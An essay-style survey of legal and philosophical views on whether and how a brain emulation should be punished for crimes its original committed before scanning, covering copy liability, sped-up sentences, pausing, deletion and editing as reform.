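Lawyers and philosophers have discussed uploading for decades, but they have mostly asked whether an upload may own property, sign contracts, vote or stay switched on. They rarely mention crimes committed before the scan, and when they do, they often only pose the question. A legislature that wanted rules in place before the first scan would therefore have to write most of them itself. Still, most of these writers have a view about who counts as a person, and that view usually implies something about Dana's case.

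### Persons, clones and subscriptions

In *Do Androids Dream?*, Hubbard (2011) imagines a university computer system that announces it is a person, refuses to be a slave and offers 70% of its computing capacity in return for power and upkeep. Hubbard would let such a machine own itself if it could think and communicate in complex ways, had a sense of being a self with a plan for its life, and could live in a community with others, if only out of mutual self-interest.

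A working emulation would have these capacities if Dana had them. One murder can't disqualify it from living in a community, because by that standard human murderers would stop being persons too. The test would therefore help a prosecutor who wants to treat the emulation as a defendant. But it covers only present capacities, so it can't distinguish the emulation in case A from the one in case D, which has the same capacities but has killed nobody.

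Brenner (2013), in *Humans and Humans+*, considers people who improve their own minds and bodies with technology. She notes that criminal law treats being a person as all or nothing. She sees no need to reinvent criminal responsibility for enhanced humans, though she expects difficult questions. That seems right for the early stages of gradual uploading, when a court would try Dana just as it would try somebody with a cochlear implant. Once no brain is left, though, a court that doubts whether she is a person would still have to treat her fully as one or not at all.

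Denisov, Russkevich and Muradyan (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Issue of Criminal Law*, predict that the law will recognise a person's "digital clone" as capable of committing crimes. They think that the usual theory of guilt, which is based on what an offender realised, foresaw and desired, can apply to digital persons only through a legal fiction. They don't discuss crimes committed before the scan. Dana's intent would need no such fiction, because she formed it with an ordinary human brain, but a court would still have to decide whether the emulation is the person who formed it. The article describes digital cloning as the continuation of a person's life, which suggests that the emulation is guilty, but it also calls the digital person a copy of a living being, which suggests that it is not.

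In *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, published in JURIST, João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin discuss the television series *Upload*, in which a company scans dying people and runs them in a virtual world. The law there doesn't recognize uploads, so they can't work, own property or make contracts, and whoever pays for an upload's account may freeze, alter or delete it. Marinotti and Lubin worry that this amounts to servitude, but they don't discuss crimes. If Dana woke up in that world, no court would try her, but the account holder could delete her because of the murder or to save the cost of the subscription.

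### Every copy answers

Anders Sandberg proposed in 1997 that all copies of a person should be responsible for what happened in their shared past. Later, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he asked whether all the copies are legally culpable for what that person did before being copied. He listed this with similar questions about contracts and marriages, and answered none of them.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, come closer to giving an argument for his rule. The law holds people responsible for what they did long ago, even if they have changed a great deal since. Two related instances of an AI may be more alike than a person at twenty and the same person at fifty, so Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively suggest that such instances may share rights and responsibilities. Their examples are intellectual property and reputation, not crime.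 But they also hold that an emulation can count as the survival of the person who was scanned, much like waking from a coma. People who wake from comas can still stand trial for earlier crimes, so this view implies that the emulation in case A is guilty.

The comparison with ordinary life shows that being unlike the offender need not excuse someone. It doesn't show that being like the offender is enough to convict. If it were, Dana's innocent twin would be guilty too. Two copies that share a copyright own one copyright between them, but if they share responsibility for a murder, it is unclear whether they should serve twenty years each or twenty years between them.

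The main objection to punishing every copy is that one mistake about identity could lead a court to punish many innocent people. If the court wrongly decides that an emulation is the person who committed the crime, and applies the same reasoning to a thousand copies, it imprisons a thousand innocent people.

Some people have gone further and considered punishing copies that separated before the crime. In a 2001 mailing-list discussion, Lee Corbin suggested that if a duplicate's crime came from a low-level impulse, only that duplicate should be held responsible. If it came from beliefs or an ideology, he thought society ought to consider punishing all the close duplicates. Under this rule, the emulation in case D might go to prison if Dana killed out of a conviction she already held when she was scanned. That would punish the emulation for its beliefs alone, since it took no part in the killing.

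The economist Robin Hanson (2001) replied to Corbin in terms of deterrence. He thought the other duplicates should clearly go free if the split happened too long ago for the original to have foreseen and prevented the crime. If the original could have prevented it, he considered punishing them more of an open question, with a stronger case if a duplicate was easier to find and punish than the culprit. Ease of capture may be relevant to deterrence, but it has no bearing on whether a duplicate is guilty.

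Even under Sandberg's narrower rule, a court would have to find out what the shared past contained. *Rules*, a chapter of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), suggests that a society of emulations, or "ems", could use archived copies of a mind from just before a key event to learn what an em knew and intended at the time. A judge could run a copy of Dana archived in the hour before the murder and ask what she was about to do. Her answer might settle whether she planned it, but she would not have killed anyone yet. She would need a lawyer at least as much as the copies on trial, since her evidence could convict them and perhaps expose her to a charge of attempted murder.

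Hanson also predicts that clans of ems will form even stronger coalitions than families do, so courts may have to work harder to keep clans from influencing verdicts. If every copy of Dana faced twenty years, they would all have a reason to hide the evidence.

### One copy answers for the rest

A proposal by the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt would let a court avoid multiplying the punishment by having one copy serve a single sentence on behalf of all of them, though she doesn't discuss crimes.

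Rothblatt (2012), in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, argues that several versions of someone can share one legal identity. She points out that people have conflicting thoughts and feelings, and that their minds change over the years, without anybody treating them as several people. She expects most versions to prefer to keep sharing an identity, because one person could then be in several places at once. If E1 and E2 in case C were one legal person, that person would presumably have to serve twenty years, and the court might let either of them serve the time.

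But a single legal identity would also cover what each version did after the copying. In case D, Dana and her emulation would be one legal person when Dana fired the gun, so the emulation might have to serve the sentence for a murder it took no part in. To prevent this, the court would have to treat the versions separately from the day of the scan, which is what the single identity was supposed to avoid.

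The main objection is that offenders could make copies to serve their sentences for them. Eric Schwitzgebel raises a domestic version of this worry in *New in Draft*. Shriya-1 loves science and hates housework, so she might create a miserable duplicate to stay at home and do the chores. Dana would have a much stronger reason to create an emulation, let it serve the twenty years and stay free herself. The public would also be no safer, because Dana would be as dangerous as the emulation in prison.

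A copy might even volunteer to be punished. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threatening personal punishment won't deter groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. They suggest that the law may have to target the group's goals, or whoever created the minds. If Dana killed a business rival, the court could take the business away from all her copies, but it could do much less if they only wanted him dead.

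In case B, Dana is an obvious candidate for punishment. *The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka 2013) describes a system in which an emulation that exists beside its original has the status of an adolescent for three to five years, and the original has to sign for most of what it does. Muzyka leaves criminal liability for another article, but under such a system it would be natural for Dana to answer for the murder while her emulation still had adolescent status. In another version, the emulation would stay subordinate until the original died and would then receive all the original's rights. Muzyka expects that version to lead to bloodshed, and it would give an emulation with Dana's temper a good reason to kill Dana.

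### No copy answers

Muzyka also considers treating an emulation as its original's fully grown descendant, with the same surname but its own first name. It would be responsible for its own actions from the start but would not share the original's copyrights or seat on a company's board. Children don't serve their parents' prison sentences, so Dana's emulation would be innocent in case B.

But when the original is dying or dead, Muzyka considers treating the emulation as the same person, who takes over the original's rights, fortune and debts without inheritance proceedings. A legislature that adopted both ideas would make Dana's emulation guilty in case A and innocent in case B, although the emulation itself is identical in both cases.

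Muzyka suggests that people might keep a paused emulation as insurance and start it only after they die, which raises another problem. Suppose Dana stores one in January, runs up a debt and commits the murder in March, and dies in April. If the law treats the emulation as Dana, the emulation seems to take on both the debt and responsibility for the murder. The law would need a separate rule to make it pay the debt without blaming it for the murder.

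Rothblatt suggests that when someone has been declared dead and then revived, the law could either treat the revived version as a new person and issue a birth certificate, or annul the death certificate retroactively and accept that the person never died. She doesn't choose between them. With a new birth certificate, Dana's emulation would have an excellent defence. If the court annulled the death certificate, Dana would be alive and the prosecution could continue.

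A sensible court would not let the emulation claim Dana's house by saying it is Dana and also avoid punishment for her crimes by saying it is a new person, unless the law deliberately used different rules for property and punishment.

Rothblatt would also let versions separate later, through something like a no-fault divorce. A version that wanted its own identity would present expert psychological evidence that it had become different enough from its predecessor. A newly started emulation of Dana would be unlikely to qualify, but one that had been running for forty years might. The comparison with divorce suggests that separating should not clear the emulation of the murder, because a divorce ends a marriage without cancelling the couple's existing debts.

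Conscious Entities (2015) gives a more radical reason for blaming no copy. In its example, a robot called Crimbot 1 does something bad, and engineers then move its program into a new body, where it confesses. The engineers could make any number of such copies, and it seems absurd that all of them should deserve punishment for what one robot did. The blog argues that robots like these don't have real personal identity and so can't be moral agents.

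If this reasoning covers emulations, it implies that none of them is responsible for any crime. But it may imply the same about human beings. If being copyable stops somebody from being a moral agent, the invention of a harmless brain scanner would end everyone's responsibility, including that of people who were never scanned. A defender could reply that only actual copying matters, but then Dana could escape responsibility by having a copy made.

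The main objection to acquitting every copy is that an offender could escape punishment by being scanned, if she survives as the emulation. Sandberg's rule protects emulations that split off before the crime without allowing this escape.

### Twenty years in ten minutes

If a court did sentence the emulation, it would have to say whether the twenty years are measured in the emulation's subjective time or in time outside the simulation. In *Enhanced punishment* (2013), the philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed how technology might make prison sentences more severe. She was responding to the case of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old boy who was starved, tormented and murdered by his mother and stepfather. Each of them received at least thirty years in prison. One possibility Roache described was to upload a criminal and run the upload a million times faster than normal, so that it could serve a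 thousand years in eight and a half hours.

The clock time needed for a sentence is the experienced time divided by the emulation's speed. A thousand years is 8,766,000 hours, and dividing that by a million gives about 8.8 hours, slightly more than Roache's figure. The table shows the same calculation for Dana's sentence.

| Speed of the emulation | Clock time needed for it to experience 20 years | What it experiences in 20 calendar years |
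|---|---|---|
| Paused | It never would | Nothing |
| A tenth of normal | 200 years | 2 years |
| Normal | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 times normal | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 times normal | About 7.3 days | 20,000 years |
| 1,000,000 times normal | About 10½ minutes | 20 million years |

At the highest speed, if the operator ended the sentence an hour late, the emulation would serve an extra 114 years.

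The higher speeds are speculative but not absurd. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions of times faster, given enough hardware. Roache says a fast sentence would cost taxpayers much less than keeping a human prisoner alive for a thousand years. That is probably true, but Shulman and Bostrom say the cost of hardware rises roughly in line with speed at first, and more steeply near the limits of the technology. Running Dana's emulation ten times faster would need about ten times the hardware for a tenth of the time, so the computing would cost about the same.

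Shulman and Bostrom argue that experienced time is the right measure of how much a digital mind gains from a longer life. Measuring a prisoner's loss in the same way would leave out part of it. An ordinary prisoner comes out to find her children grown up and her parents perhaps dead, whereas an emulation that served its sentence in ten and a half minutes of ordinary time would find the lives of everyone it knew almost unchanged. The sentence would also protect the public for only those ten and a half minutes. If the aim was to keep Dana's emulation away from other people until it was less dangerous, the sentence would work only if the emulation had changed enough while serving it.

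People outside would also find it hard to visit. To an emulation running a million times faster than normal, a word that took one second to say would last more than eleven days. Unless other people were emulated at the same speed, the prison sentence would amount to solitary confinement.

Luke Davies, in Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, objects that sentences like these would be psychological torture. Part of his argument concerns drugs that stretch a prisoner's sense of time, which would leave prisoners alone with their thoughts because their minds would speed up while the world did not. A simulated prison could avoid that by running at the prisoner's speed. But Davies also thinks that a thousand years of simulated labour would do severe psychological damage, and it isn't clear that any improvement in the simulation would prevent that. Sandberg replied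 that people adapt better than we tend to expect, but he still thought that rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from others were more plausible reasons for punishment, and that neither needed extra suffering. Nobody knows what a thousand years would do to a human mind, and that seems a good reason not to impose such a sentence.

In *The future of punishment*, Roache later explained that she did not endorse any of these methods. She also pointed out that it isn't always clear whether a change makes a punishment harsher. A sentence of three hundred years sounds worse than one of thirty, but many American prisoners facing execution ask for life imprisonment instead, apparently preferring the longer punishment.

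Before uploading a prisoner, the state would have to be sure that the scan would move them onto the computer, rather than kill them or merely make a copy. Roache seriously doubted from the start that anyone would settle this well enough. If she is right, a state should never scan a living prisoner to punish the upload. Dana's emulation already exists, so in its case the same doubt is a reason to question the conviction.

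According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time, so that they can interact properly with the rest of society. This right would solve most of these problems for prisoners, because an emulation running at normal speed would serve a twenty-year sentence as twenty years in both calendar time and its own experience, and could meet with its lawyer.

### Pausing and deletion

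Pausing an emulation would keep the public completely safe from it, but a twenty-year pause would feel to it like an instant. The punishment would be what it missed, which might be a great deal for someone with young children and almost nothing for someone without friends.

Pausing might be more useful before a trial. Innocent people sometimes spend months in jail awaiting trial, and a paused emulation would not experience the wait. It would still lose those months with people outside, and the court would have to wake it whenever its lawyer needed its help. Pausing could also postpone a sentence. Roache mentions a novel by Vernor Vinge, *Marooned in Realtime*, in which authorities can delay a criminal's punishment by freezing them in time. But if a pause has no end date, nobody may ever restart the emulation, which could amount to executing it without a judge having sentenced it to death.

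Denisov and colleagues think it reasonable that the law will eventually need special punishments such as reprogramming, deactivation and shutdown. They also want murder laws to protect digital persons, and they expect the legal definition of death to include what we now call the destruction of computer information. A shutdown that preserves the person's file is just a long pause, but one that destroys the only file is a death penalty by their standard, and a country that has abolished capital punishment should not allow it.

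Backups make executions harder to define. Sandberg says that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which someone deletes an emulation and restores it from a backup, without its most recent memories. If the state deleted Dana's emulation and an accomplice started last month's backup, the emulation would lose a month of memories but still be under sentence of death. To execute it completely, the state would have to find and destroy every file made after the murder. The state should not destroy any file from before the murder, since that copy is innocent.

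A state that executed an emulation might keep one sealed backup in case new evidence cleared the emulation. This would be an improvement on executing human beings, who can't be restored after a wrongful conviction. But people who think a restored copy is a new person would say the court had still killed an innocent person and then released someone else.

### Editing as reform

Editing could mean removing Dana's grudge or adding remorse. In *More cyborg justice*, Roache imagines a drug that gives criminals intense empathy for their victims and remorse for what they did. The experience would have to be unpleasant enough to satisfy people who think criminals deserve to suffer. She suggests that criminals might choose between the drug and a long prison sentence, and that the drug could be more humane, though she isn't certain.

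An operator might produce the same effect in an emulation by changing its file. Whether this would count as real remorse depends on how the change worked. If the change helped the emulation understand what it was like to be the victim, the regret that followed could be its own response to the murder. If the operator just switched on a feeling of guilt, the emulation might feel guilty without understanding why the murder was wrong.

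The state might also edit badly, or use reform as an excuse to make prisoners obedient. Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting some kinds of mental modification and letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind observe the effects of a change, then approve or veto it. For example, the court could edit one copy of Dana's emulation, let the unedited version talk to it, and proceed only if the unedited version agreed. This would be a useful check on mistakes, but a prisoner with twenty years to serve has a strong motive to approve anything that leads to release.

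The procedure also leaves the court with two copies. The edited copy may be ready for release, but the unedited one is as dangerous as before, and if every copy is responsible for the murder, it still has to serve twenty years. If the court deletes the unedited copy, the court has executed a prisoner who agreed to be reformed. The court could instead apply the approved edit to the unedited copy and delete the test copy, but the test copy might be the more remorseful of the two and want to go on living.

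Editing an emulation without its consent is harder to justify. In the discussion of Davies's article, Sandberg noted that people's right to their own bodies is arguably more basic than their right to freedom. That would explain why a state may imprison people but may not operate on them against their will. An emulation's file is the closest thing it has to a body, so the same argument would allow the state to confine it but not to rewrite it. Consent matters even more for large changes. On theories that tie identity to memory and character, removing one grudge would leave Dana much as she was, but replacing most of her character would end her life and create a different person.
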